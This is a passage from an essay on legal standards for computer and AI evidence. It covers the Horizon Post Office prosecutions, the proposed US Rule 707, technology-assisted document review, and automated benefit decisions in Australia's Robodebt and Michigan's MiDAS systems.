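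Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that people take more care when carelessness has consequences, so a sheriff's department has less reason to keep its warrant list accurate if it can use whatever it finds after a mistaken arrest. She also noted that the department did not routinely check the list for errors.

That last fact weakens the majority's position. Officers had testified that they could not remember another mistake of this kind, but without an audit, they would have learned of one only by accident. Under the majority's rule, a defendant needs evidence of widespread errors or recklessness, and a department that never looks for errors will have little to hand over. People who are arrested on a withdrawn warrant while carrying nothing illegal don't appear in these cases, because there is no evidence to exclude. For these reasons, a database needs an audit as much as an AI system does.

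### The Horizon prosecutions

The Post Office, which the British government owns, relies on subpostmasters to run most of its local branches. From 1999 it gave them a computer system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, which recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters repay these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

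English law once barred computer-produced documents from evidence, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, unless the party relying on them showed that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the document. Computer Weekly quotes a former police officer who remembers having to write "system statements" to meet this requirement.

Prosecutors, including the Post Office, found the rule a nuisance. According to the Law Gazette, the head of the Post Office's criminal law division wrote to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, in July 1995. The division head called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and proposed a presumption that the machine was in working order. The division head also wrote that the Post Office might need computerised accounts to prosecute subpostmasters, and that such cases could fail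 on technical grounds.

In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69, which it thought served "no useful purpose". *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note on the security researchers' blog Bentham's Gaze, sets out the Commission's reasoning. Without section 69, courts would fall back on an older presumption that mechanical instruments were in order unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Commission expected this to cover computers. It saw that a defendant who knew nothing about the machine might be unable to find evidence of a malfunction. But it believed that courts would take this into account and require very little evidence to rebut the presumption from someone who could not be expected to produce more. Most of the people it consulted agreed that this would work fairly.

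Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in 2000. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data.

The defendants could not do what the Commission had expected of them. They saw only the screen in their own branch, while the organisation accusing them held the error records. A worn-out scale may stick or give a different weight each time, but a software error can produce accounts that look normal. Bentham's Gaze notes that someone who does not know how a system fails cannot know which documents to ask for to reveal the failure. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, points out that subpostmasters were not computer experts or forensic accountants.

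Those who disputed Horizon's figures in court took a large risk. Lee Castleton contested a shortfall of about £26,000 in a civil case without a lawyer, lost in 2007, and faced a bill of more than £300,000 for the Post Office's costs. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at trial that Horizon was to blame, and the defence repeatedly asked for more information about its faults. A jury convicted her in 2010, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

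Part of the mistake was statistical. To use invented figures, suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and the computer shows a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. Most people would say a computer that is right 99.99% of the time is working properly, but this one would produce 52 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters cause another 52, half of the people under suspicion are innocent. The same problem arises whenever an institution acts only on the exceptions a system reports. The court needed to know how often a reported shortfall was false, and it could not learn that by presuming the computer worked properly.

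Courts began overturning the convictions only after several hundred subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions on one day in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by legislation.

### Whether the presumption was to blame

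The British government has put most of the blame for the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, rather than on the presumption, in the Ministry of Justice's January 2025 press release *The use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. On this view, changing the presumption would not protect anyone from a party that misleads the court.

Elkington (2024), in *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, makes a similar case in more detail, arguing that section 69 was a weak safeguard even before its repeal. In *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a store detective rather than an expert vouch for the computer behind a shop's till rolls. In *DPP v McKeown*, which concerned a breath tester with an inaccurate clock, it held that section 69 required only that the computer was operating properly, and that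 the magistrates or jury should decide whether its output was true. A Post Office manager might therefore have satisfied the section by testifying that Horizon was running normally. Elkington would keep the presumption, make it a crime to withhold evidence collected for a prosecution, and have judges warn juries about digital evidence as they already do about eyewitnesses.

There are two further reasons to doubt that the repeal was decisive. First, according to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, nobody seems to have quoted the presumption in any case involving a subpostmaster. Second, prosecutors also obtained convictions in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force and the Post Office used an earlier accounting program, Capture. Campaigners say these convictions are equally unsafe. *Post Office Capture appeal objections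 not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that the Post Office was still resisting the first appeal in June 2026. If the campaigners are right, the old rule did not protect Capture's users.

Even so, the disclosure failures and the presumption are hard to separate. A presumption puts the burden of finding faults on whoever is least able to find them, which is tolerable only if the other side hands over its records. Withholding records helped the Post Office under the presumption, but would have hurt its case if it had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable. A rule can have this effect without being quoted in court, because it shapes what each side thinks it has to prepare. And the Post Office had expected section 69 to cause some of its prosecutions to fail.

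Bentham's Gaze proposes a middle course. When a party has reasonable grounds to challenge important computer evidence, the other side would first disclose records that any well-run system already has, such as a list of known bugs, audit reports and procedures for controlling changes. The court would order a closer examination only if these records revealed a problem or didn't exist. This seems the best of the proposals, since it takes little effort when a system is sound and does not require the defendant to guess what went wrong. The benefits agency could do the same by attaching a list of the system's known faults and its latest audit to every notice it sends to a claimant.

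### Attempts at reform

In its January 2025 press release, the government announced a twelve-week call for evidence on the presumption. It acknowledged that a change could help defendants and put more of the burden on whoever supplies the evidence. But it worried that making prosecutors prove that every device works could delay cases. Computer evidence now appears in a large share of prosecutions, including fraud cases with thousands of digital documents.

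According to the Law Gazette, the ministry tentatively suggested new rules for evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not for evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings. The breath test is an awkward example of recorded evidence because the Alcotest calculates its result, and the fault that the reviewers found in New Jersey was in that calculation.

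The call for evidence closed in April 2025. With no change in sight, Baroness Chakrabarti tried twice to amend the Victims and Courts Bill in the House of Lords. Her first amendment, in February 2026, would have brought back section 69. She argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases and that AI made it more dangerous, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her second amendment, in March, was more flexible. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. For example, a text message that both sides accepted would have needed no proof.

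Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister, Baroness Levitt, when he told the House that other countries were stricter. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot said that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. That is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions of delay, but a short summary of foreign law shows little about how often courts there apply these rules strictly.

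Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments. The Parallel Parliament record of the March debate suggests this was because Arbuthnot had left a meeting with the minister believing that the government would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Arbuthnot complained that that approach would leave the presumption in place.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working. The committee approved some amendments, subject to adjustments, so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. The amendments are meant to promote compliance with existing law, including section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which requires the prosecution to prove that information a person supplied was accurate if a machine's output depends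 on it. But the section expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated.

The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which ministers approved in June, did not include any change on computer evidence. So eighteen months after the call for evidence began, the presumption that had applied to Horizon still applied to computers in general. (In the United States, an advisory committee reviewed a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence in May, as Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, reports.)

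### How far an AI system resembles an instrument

An AI system is easier to approve than a scale in one respect. Scales differ slightly when they leave the factory, and they wear out in different ways. Copies of an AI model are identical and do not wear out, so one thorough test covers every copy that runs with the same settings. But the copies also share every fault. A badly adjusted scale affects the customers of one shop, while a software error like Horizon's can appear in any branch in the country.

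An AI system is also harder to test than a scale. A scale measures one quantity, and its errors vary smoothly. If it is accurate at one kilogram and at two, it is almost certainly accurate at one and a half, so an inspector can verify it with a few weights. An AI system that reads $400 and $500 correctly from two payslips may still read $450 as $4,500 on a third because the layout is unusual. The agency therefore needs hundreds of test cases, and laboratories don't keep standard cases of undeclared income as they do standard weights.

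Engineers also know why a speed meter works. The formula for the frequency of the reflected wave applies to every car and lets them predict when the device will be wrong. For example, a stationary radar aimed at 10 degrees to the road reads about 1.5% too low, which favours the driver. The judges in Wisconsin could write sensible conditions for moving radar because experts could explain how it fails. There is no comparable theory of when a language model will mistake rent for income, so the agency has to find the conditions that cause this error by testing, and it may not think to test an important one.

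The errors also differ in size. Police can subtract 3 km/h from a speed reading because most errors are smaller than that. If the $400 is the sister's rent, the correct figure is zero, and a small deduction would not have protected the claimant.

Finally, an approved instrument stays the same until someone applies to change it. The New Jersey court in *Chun* examined a particular version of the Alcotest's software, and the court in *Green* would not extend approval from one laser to another. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby wants a similar system for software in general, in which accredited people would issue certificates of reliability modelled on the annual safety test for British cars. Because a developer may replace an AI model within months, each certificate would have to name the version it covers, as a track record must.

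These objections apply much more to some of the agency's findings than to others. Copying the amount and date of a deposit from a bank record is close to what an instrument does. The task is narrow, anyone with the record can find the right answer in a minute, and the agency can keep a fixed version of the software for it. Deciding whose money it is goes well beyond that. Radar only measured speed, and the court still had to decide whose car it was and whether the driver had broken the law. The agency could likewise presume that $400 arrived in the account every month, as long as the claimant can see the record and dispute it, but it would still have to prove that the money was the claimant's.

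## When courts should accept AI output as proof

Suppose the claimant with the sister's rent faces fraud charges in an American federal court, and prosecutors want to show the jury the system's finding of $400 a month. They first have to authenticate the printout, which means showing that it is the system's output. The judge then decides whether the method behind it is reliable enough for the jury to hear the finding. If it is, the jury decides how much weight to give the finding. For a small class of facts, the judge can skip these steps by taking judicial notice.

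### The existing rules

To authenticate an item, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the item is what the party says it is. For computer output, Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party do this by describing the process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify this in writing instead of testifying in court.

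Fake recordings have put some strain on this low standard. A witness who recognises the people in a video can usually get it before a jury, even if the other side has good reason to call it a deepfake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, is holding a proposed Rule 901(c) in reserve. Under this rule, a party alleging an AI fabrication would have to produce some evidence of it, and the other side would then have to convince the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee has not rushed, since only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

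The claimant objects that the $400 finding is wrong, not that the prosecutors forged it. For human experts, Rule 702 covers such objections. The party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A forensic accountant who used the agency's system to conclude that the claimant hid income would have to meet this standard.

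The prosecutors could instead call a clerk who typed in the claimant's name and printed the answer. The clerk offers no expert opinion, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, gives the similar example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program without knowing how it works.

The hearsay rule probably doesn't keep an AI system's conclusions out of court. It excludes many statements made outside court because nobody can cross-examine the person who made them. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had placed on a satellite image was not hearsay, because a program had placed it and no person had asserted anything. A machine's conclusion can therefore face fewer obstacles than one from an accountant who doesn't testify, even though nobody can cross-examine either of them.

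The last of the existing rules, Rule 201, governs judicial notice. It covers facts generally known in the court's jurisdiction, and facts that a judge can accurately and readily determine from a source whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question.

### The redraft of Rule 707

The committee has proposed Rule 707 to address the gap. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first version for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. That version covered "machine-generated" evidence and exempted "simple scientific instruments". Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad and "simple scientific instruments" too vague. In May 2026 the committee considered a redraft that covers only artificial intelligence and drops the exemption.

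Clause (a) applies when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and Rule 702 would have applied if a witness had said the same thing. The party must then meet Rule 702's four requirements, which the redraft repeats in full. Copying a deposit from a bank record would probably fall outside the clause, because a witness needs no expertise to read out a figure. Inferring from payment patterns that the money belonged to the claimant is closer to an accountant's opinion, so the clause would probably cover it.

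Under clause (b), the party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though "in exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof. In its draft note to the rule, the committee mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low rate of error, but it expects that parties will ordinarily be unable to meet the standard without an expert.

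Clause (c) sets no deadline but requires reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair opportunity to respond. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee throughout, wants an exception for good cause, because defendants may discover only during the trial that they need an expert.

Clause (d) exempts facts that a court may judicially notice. Clause (e) uses the definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, and it may not be much clearer than "machine-generated". A breath tester, for example, calculates an alcohol level from a physical measurement, and lawyers could dispute whether that is a prediction. The Department of Justice raised a similar concern about the many courtroom technologies that combine AI with something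 else.

### What a judge would examine

The draft note lists several things for judges to consider. The table applies them to the fraud case.

| What the judge would consider | What it would mean for the $400 finding |
|---|---|
| Whether the inputs are adequate, including training data that represent the population in the case | Whether the training data included people who share bank accounts |
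| Whether the system has a record of validation in sufficiently similar circumstances | How often findings about shared accounts are wrong |
| What the system records and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output | Whether the agency still has the same version and the files it read |
| Whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it | Whether the claimant's own expert can run it |
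| Whether the opponent has enough information about how and why it works | Whether the claimant has received as much as a human accountant would have had to disclose |

The system's error rate in similar circumstances could decide this case. With the earlier figures, the system is wrong in about 1% of all findings but in 10% of those about people who share an account. Prosecutors would naturally present the 1%. A judge who asked about similar cases would learn of the 10%, and a finding with that error rate is a weak basis for convicting anyone if the prosecution has little other evidence.

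Neither Rule 702 nor the redraft sets a maximum error rate. The phrase "more likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable, so a system would not pass merely because it was right 51% of the time.

The draft note is stricter about systems that nobody can explain. In most cases the judge should find that the party has failed to prove such a method reliable. But the party can still succeed if an expert describes how developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. Parties relying on large language models would usually need this exception, since no expert can trace a finding about rent through a model's parameters. This seems right, because an audit of shared accounts would reveal how often the system mistakes rent for income, which an explanation of its training would not.

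The redraft would also stop parties from using a certificate to avoid showing that output is reliable, because a certificate under Rule 902(13) would establish only that the output is authentic. Output that meets the reliability standard automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but satisfying that rule would not be enough to show reliability.

### Whether to insist on an expert

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the first version without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Much of the disagreement was about experts, and the committee's Reporter, Daniel Capra, prepared three alternatives. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge. Another also required an expert at trial. The committee preferred the third, which led to the word "ordinarily" in the redraft.

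People who want an expert in every case point out that someone has to connect a validation study to the facts in dispute, for instance by confirming that the study used the same version of the system and included claimants who share accounts. If the expert also testifies at trial, the defence can question them. But this requirement would make Rule 707 almost redundant, because a party with an expert at trial already has to satisfy Rule 702.

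Others would accept validation tests without expert testimony. Capra told the committee that experts may become less necessary as the technology develops. The history of radar partly supports this, since courts eventually stopped asking engineers to repeat the same explanation. An expert who can only read out a study's results adds expense but little information, and a defendant who wants to use AI evidence may have to pay that expense too.

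The redraft's compromise is sensible for new systems, particularly if "provide an expert" can mean a written statement. Roth reads it that way, because parties already submit experts' conclusions by affidavit when judges decide on reliability. An affidavit could link the study to the case without the cost of a day in court. But the words "exceptional circumstances" may later become too narrow. If fifty judges have examined the same version of a system for the same task, another expert is unlikely to tell the court anything new, even though nothing about the case is exceptional.

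A different group of critics objected to tying the rule to Rule 702 at all. Written testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) includes the complaint that readers would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. Capra replied that experts often rely on AI themselves. With separate standards, the same output could face one test when an expert presented it and another when a clerk did.

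### Whether the rule is premature

The Department of Justice would rather have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that the anticipated problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert had not yet materialised. She argued that judges can already demand experts under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. The American Bar Association also considers Rule 707 redundant, according to LexVisio (2026), a directory of expert witnesses. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the first version of Rule 707 would probably encourage unreliable evidence. This could happen if parties took a rule about AI evidence without an expert as an invitation to leave the expert out.

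Roth answers that current law already lets such evidence in. She gave the example of Cellebrite, software that police use to extract data from phones. If the software only copies the messages, its output may need little explanation. But it can also analyse them and name a suspect's key contacts, and a judge could admit that conclusion today through a lay witness without applying Rule 702. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, made the same distinction and said that defenders were already seeing such AI analysis in their cases. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports similar warnings from civil and criminal litigators that judges accept AI evidence at face value. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in February 2026 because AI output often functions like expert testimony.

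Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the Department of Justice offers a great deal of computer evidence and public defenders have to answer it. On the narrower legal point, Roth is more convincing. Rule 611 allows a judge to ask for an expert but doesn't require it, so the claimant's protection depends on who hears the case. The shortage of reported disputes is also weak evidence that the problem is rare. If a clerk introduces a printout and the defence lawyer doesn't realise that an AI system drew the conclusion, nobody objects and no judge writes an opinion about it.

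The critics have a stronger argument about timing. A definition the committee wrote in 2026 could be out of date before it applied to any trial, because federal rules take years to pass through the required stages.

On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed that the redraft would need a new round of public comment if the rule went forward, but decided not to propose one yet. It agreed unanimously to discuss the redraft with AI experts and practising lawyers in the autumn. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, received the redraft for information only at its meeting on 3 and 4 June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

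The committee scheduled the autumn discussion for 15 October. The discussion was partly to decide whether the rules on AI output and deepfakes were necessary at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. On 16 October IBTimes UK still described judges as considering changes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 is therefore still only a draft, but judges can already ask the questions in its note under the existing rules.

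### What the jury can do with the finding

The AI system's finding remains open to dispute after the court admits it. The prosecutors still have to prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, the claimant can show the jury the lease, and the jurors can disbelieve the finding.

Jurors may trust a printout because the judge admitted it, it gives an exact figure, and it came from a computer. The draft note therefore recommends that judges consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This instruction is easy to give, but it doesn't help jurors work out whether the particular finding before them is wrong.

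Cross-examination often reveals what a finding failed to take into account. If a human accountant had produced this finding, the defence lawyer could ask whether the accountant had seen the lease, whose money it was, and how many shared accounts the accountant had investigated before. If the accountant admitted that the lease would have changed the conclusion, the prosecution would lose most of its case. The clerk who presents the AI system's printout can't answer any of these questions.

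The draft note suggests some substitutes. The defence could introduce studies and expert testimony against the system, or show that its outputs have contradicted each other. If the defence has access to the same version, it could also rerun the system with the lease in the file. If the finding disappears, the jury learns that the system lacked the decisive document. A system can be easier to test in this way than a person, because an expert can change one fact at a time and repeat the analysis hundreds of times.

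All of this depends on access, time and money. A supplier may refuse access to protect its trade secrets, or may have retired the version that produced the finding. Asking the system to explain itself is a poor alternative, because a language model can generate a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and that reason may not describe how it reached the answer.

The Sixth Amendment guarantees defendants the right to confront opposing witnesses, but this right may not extend to AI output. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a drug case could not use a substitute expert to pass on an absent analyst's findings. However, federal appeals courts have generally held that data a machine generates by itself is not a witness's statement. If courts extend that reasoning to AI conclusions, prosecutors could avoid having an analyst cross-examined by using a program instead.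 This is a good reason to demand more validation of an AI system than of a human expert, whom the defence can question.

### When a court could take judicial notice

Judicial notice is the closest courts come to treating AI output as settled, at least in civil cases. In criminal cases, jurors don't have to accept a noticed fact.

Courts already take judicial notice of distances from Google Maps. In *Lizarraga-Tirado*, an appeals court had to decide whether Google Earth or a person had put a marker on a map. The judges typed the coordinates into the program themselves, a test anyone could repeat in a minute, and got an identical marker. They took judicial notice that the program had placed the original marker automatically.

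The finding about the sister's rent is different, because running the system again would only produce another opinion about the same bank record, and the claimant has a reasonable basis for disputing the finding. At most, a court might one day take judicial notice that a particular version of the system copies amounts from bank records accurately.

The redraft of Rule 707 does not clearly separate judicial notice of a fact from judicial notice that a system is reliable. Clause (d) exempts *facts* that a court may judicially notice, such as a distance on a map, but according to the draft note, the exemption applies when the *reliability of an AI process* is subject to judicial notice. On the note's reading, a court that had recognised a system as generally reliable could admit its output without asking, under Rule 707, whether the system had worked properly in that case. Courts in the radar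 cases treated general reliability and proper operation in the particular case as separate questions, and the final wording should too.

Shapiro objected that judicial notice is too subjective to be a dependable way of exempting accepted technologies. Roth expects courts to agree, after a transition period, on which technologies qualify. That may happen with maps, but a court would have to limit its notice of an AI system to one version and one task, much as New Jersey limited its acceptance of laser speed detectors to one device.

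### Documents that no lawyer reads

Since 2012, American courts have accepted software's conclusions on a very large scale when lawyers search for documents relevant to a civil case. Before trial, each side usually has to hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses these examples to rank the rest. The lawyers then read the highest-ranked documents. Nobody reads most of the others, so the software's conclusion that they are irrelevant is treated as settled.

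Suppose software sorts a company's 950,000 documents, selecting 50,000 and rejecting 900,000. Lawyers read the 50,000 and find that 40,000 are relevant. At 50 documents an hour, reading the rejected ones would take 18,000 hours, or about a year's work for eleven people. Instead, the lawyers spend 30 hours reading a random sample of 1,500 rejected documents and find that 15 are relevant.

The sample implies that about 1% of the rejected documents, or 9,000, are relevant. The software has therefore helped the lawyers find 40,000 of about 49,000 relevant documents. This share, called recall, is about 82%.

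The estimate is imprecise. A sample of 1,500 rejected documents contained 15 relevant ones, so the 95% upper bound on the share of rejected documents that are relevant is about 1.5%. At that rate, the review would have missed almost 14,000 relevant documents, and recall would be only 74%. A sample four times as large with the same share of relevant documents would raise this lower bound on recall to about 78%.

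Reporting only the 1% can also mislead. If the lawyers had found only 2,000 relevant documents instead of 40,000, the same sample would still imply 9,000 missed ones, and recall would be 18%. A company could truthfully report that 99% of the documents it rejected were irrelevant, even though it had missed most of the relevant ones.

The first published decision to approve the method was *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case in New York that involved about three million emails. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, the same judge, Andrew Peck, said it was "black letter law" that courts would let a party use such software for its own documents. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), Peck refused to make the city use it, although he thought it would work better than the keyword search the city preferred. In *Dynamo Holdings v. Commissioner* (2016), the US Tax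 Court rejected the tax authority's complaint that the software had missed documents, holding that the law requires a reasonable search rather than a perfect one.

These courts compared the software with what lawyers achieve without it. In a 1985 study of a lawsuit over a train accident, David Blair and M. E. Maron found that lawyers' searches had retrieved about a fifth of the relevant documents when the lawyers thought they had retrieved at least three-quarters. Other emails or a witness may fill the gap left by a missed email, but in the fraud case, a false finding of hidden income can put an innocent person in prison. A miss rate of 18% can therefore be acceptable in a document search even when a much lower error rate is unacceptable in a fraud case.

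The main weakness of document review is that the company does the searching and may benefit if the most damaging emails stay among the rejected 900,000. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a price-fixing case against chicken producers, the court ordered a test to address this. A lawyer familiar with the case reviews a mixed sample of up to 3,000 documents, including 2,000 that the software rejected, without knowing how anyone had classified them before. The other side receives the results and any relevant, non-privileged documents in the sample that the company had not already handed over. Under the order, a recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate search but does not prove one, because it also matters which documents the search missed. Missing fifteen copies of a lunch invitation would lower recall as much as missing fifteen emails about fixing prices.

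## When agencies let a system decide alone

An agency often acts on a finding first and leaves the person affected to object afterward, whereas a court hears both sides before relying on one. If the benefits agency let its system cut payments without a caseworker, the claimant with the sister's rent might not learn of the finding until a smaller payment arrived.

### What a hearing is worth

In 1972 George Eldridge, who received federal disability benefits, filled in a questionnaire about his medical condition. Officials concluded that he was no longer disabled and stopped the payments. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the majority disagreed after weighing three factors:

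- the private interest that the agency's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of further safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

These factors correspond closely to the terms of the agency's formula. The private interest is the loss, L. The risk of error is p, the value of a safeguard depends on its detection rate, d, and the public cost is c. Suppose a hearing costs $400 and catches 80% of wrong findings. If 1% of findings are wrong, the hearing pays for itself only when a wrong finding costs more than $50,000.

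The Court thought that Eldridge's loss was limited, because disability benefits did not depend on being poor and anyone who won a later hearing received full back pay. It also thought a hearing would add little accuracy, since officials relied mainly on doctors' written reports. But in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it had required a hearing before an agency cut off welfare, because the recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited. Under the Eldridge test, the claimant's loss counts in full, so an agency must count all of a $20,000 loss even if only $2,000 of it falls on its own budget.

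The two sides in *Mathews* disagreed about the risk of error. One cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among decisions appealed after a first reconsideration, and the other cited an overall rate of 3.3%. Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody had investigated the uncontested decisions.

American law stops matching a cost calculation when errors become very rare. If the benefits system were wrong once in 100,000 findings, hardly any hearing would be worth its cost, so the formula would recommend having none. The law would still require notice and some chance to respond, because the Court treated the opportunity to be heard as fundamental and weighed only when and in what form an agency had to provide it. In 1976 the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the test for valuing procedure mainly as a way to reach accurate decisions and neglecting dignity and equality. A person whose income the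 state reduces has a claim to know why, even if the reason is a good one.

Giving claimants reasons also makes the system more accurate. If the agency tells a claimant that its finding rests on a transfer from her sister, and not just that there is "a discrepancy," she can send the lease the same day to explain it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income recipients had declared with their tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records showed annual totals, so the department divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

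Suppose a graduate claimed benefits from July to December, then earned A$26,000 in a job from January to June. Australia's tax year starts in July, so averaging that income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The graduate truthfully declared no income while on benefits, but now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights.

Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same wage all year, but they seldom need benefits, so the department was using the method on the population for which it worked worst. An expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme explains in The Conversation that averaging was unlikely to be right for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

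Before Robodebt, officials often asked employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the department instead asked recipients to disprove its averaged income figure. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme covered debts going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone might need payslips more than five years old. If they could not produce them, the department used the averaged figure to calculate the debt. The department had shifted the work of checking, without reducing it, to people who often could not do it.

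The government kept the scheme running for three years after heavy public criticism in 2016. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Justice Bernard Murphy, approving a class-action settlement in 2021, put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. The government had collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023). In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

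The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the royal commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In the preface to the commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

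Robodebt's conclusions did not answer the legal question. An audit of the tax records might have found almost no mistakes, because the annual totals were usually right. The department needed evidence that its fortnightly figures were accurate, and comparing a few dozen of them with real payslips would have shown how inaccurate they were.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS system also used averaged wages, and between October 2013 and August 2015 it could find that people had committed fraud and penalize them with no employee involved. According to the complaint in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which a federal appeals court considered in 2019, the system sent people a questionnaire and found fraud automatically if they did not answer within ten days. Many recipients had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked the account where the questions arrived.

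The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which the computer had started the case and an investigator had then handled it. The often-repeated figure of 93% comes from earlier in the review, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). A reversal means that the state could no longer defend its finding of fraud, though the person may still have received the wrong amount of benefit because of an honest mistake.

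None of the people in this review had appealed. An agency that counted only successful appeals as errors would have recorded no errors in these cases, though about 70% of the findings were wrong.

The 44% reversal rate is a reason for caution about human review. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) was halfway through reviewing the cases with some staff involvement and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed. Of those reversals, 72% involved averaged wages, so the investigators had probably started from the same misleading figures as the computer. The two reversal rates do not show how many errors investigators caught, because the cases they received may have differed from the rest.

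The penalties made each error expensive. Government Technology reports that Michigan charged a penalty of four times the overpayment, the highest in the country, and collected it by taking wages and tax refunds. If the benefits agency did the same, seven months of the sister's $400 rent would become a $2,800 overpayment and an $11,200 penalty.

MiDAS had no track record that could justify letting it act alone, and it treated a failure to respond as an admission of fraud. An audit of 20 randomly chosen findings would have been enough to stop it, since on average it would have turned up 17 that the state could not defend. At the benefits agency's prices, that audit would have cost $3,000. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) put the refunds from the reviews at more than $20.8 million.

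Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and a court settlement made that change binding in 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

### An eye test that needs no doctor

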